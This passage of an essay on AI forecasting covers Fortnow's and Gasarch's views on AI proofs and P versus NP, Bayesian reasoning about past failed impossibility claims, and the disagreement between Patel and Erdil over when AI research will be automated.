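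If he was right about how hard the matrix problem was, AI has already done something almost as hard as settling P versus NP. But he may have overestimated the difficulty, in which case the solution shows less about P versus NP. Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but nine days later he was still telling readers not to expect P versus NP to be settled soon.

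Fortnow's forecasts are a reason for some caution about his view. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and checking the proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except on P versus NP, which he believes needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

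His co-blogger Bill Gasarch has predicted the same proof both too early and too late. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalled that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions, by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months.

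Gasarch's post also describes a good way to make a claim about one method. Complexity theorists have proved *barrier results*, which show that certain techniques can't settle P versus NP. For example, if every computer could consult a service that instantly answered some type of question, P would equal NP for some services but not for others. So no proof that works regardless of the service can settle the problem. This rules out a precisely defined set of techniques and leaves the rest open, so anyone with a new idea can check whether the barrier applies to it. Few claims about the limits of neural networks have had such a clearly defined scope.

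Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson gives a probability. Both know far more than almost anyone choosing between them, so the reasonable position for an outsider is to be unsure. Strong new results about ordinary programs, which can do more than add and multiply, would favour Aaronson's view.

### Do past failures count against new claims?

One reader, Patrick, challenged Fortnow in the comments by comparing P versus NP with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Patrick suggested that a few centuries ago someone might have said nobody could ever prove the conjecture, because a proof would have to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler proposed it.

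This shows that "you would have to rule out every possibility" isn't a good reason to despair, but Patrick picked an example that worked out, so it doesn't show that P versus NP will be solved. People also spent about two thousand years looking for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one.

The argument that past impossibility claims failed, so the latest one will too, suffers from the same selection effect. Even a list of bad *reasons* is less useful than it looks. Let *R* stand for some feature of a claim, such as an argument from what current systems get wrong. Then

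$$\frac{P(\text{fails}\mid R)}{P(\text{holds}\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid \text{fails})}{P(R\mid \text{holds})}\times\frac{P(\text{fails})}{P(\text{holds})}$$

Suppose 80% of failed claims used such an argument and only 40% of successful ones did. Hearing the argument should double the odds that a new claim will fail. But if 80% of successful claims also used it, hearing it should not change the odds. A collection of failed claims shows only how often failed claims used the argument. Successful claims may well have used it often too, since people with correct opinions often give poor reasons for them.

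The induction is stronger when the earlier cases come from a complete list made in advance, like the AI Impacts surveys or Brooks's predictions, and when they closely resemble the new case. Failed claims about code and mathematics are fairly good evidence about another task that a program can check, but poor evidence about nursing or plumbing.

Direct evidence about the obstacle is better still. If someone argues that models can't do research because they choose bad hypotheses, researchers could run Epoch AI's test on each new generation of models to see whether their hypotheses are improving. A critic of a new claim who can show that the obstacle is shrinking from one model to the next has little need to cite precedents such as Bar-Hillel's.

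### Two readings of the same year

Patel changed his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

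Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by November 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

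He then argues that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, so proofs give them only part of what they want. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

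Patel's argument is the stronger kind of induction, because he gives a reason why the new case resembles the old one. Its weak point is that Epoch AI tested almost exactly the work he has in mind, and the agents achieved only 15% of the gain. Searching for a better recipe also costs more than searching for a proof, because each attempt uses expensive computing.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself past any human expert, before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil argued that AI had gained only a few major new abilities from an enormous increase in computing power since 2012, and that there wasn't room for many more increases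 of that size.

The two men disagree more about dates than about what to do. Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%, and they agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan. Full automation is also a more demanding standard than matching experts, so the 2030 and 2040 dates aren't quite comparable.

Erdil made some predictions for 2027 that will be easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The median researcher in the 2016 survey had expected laundry folding by 2022.
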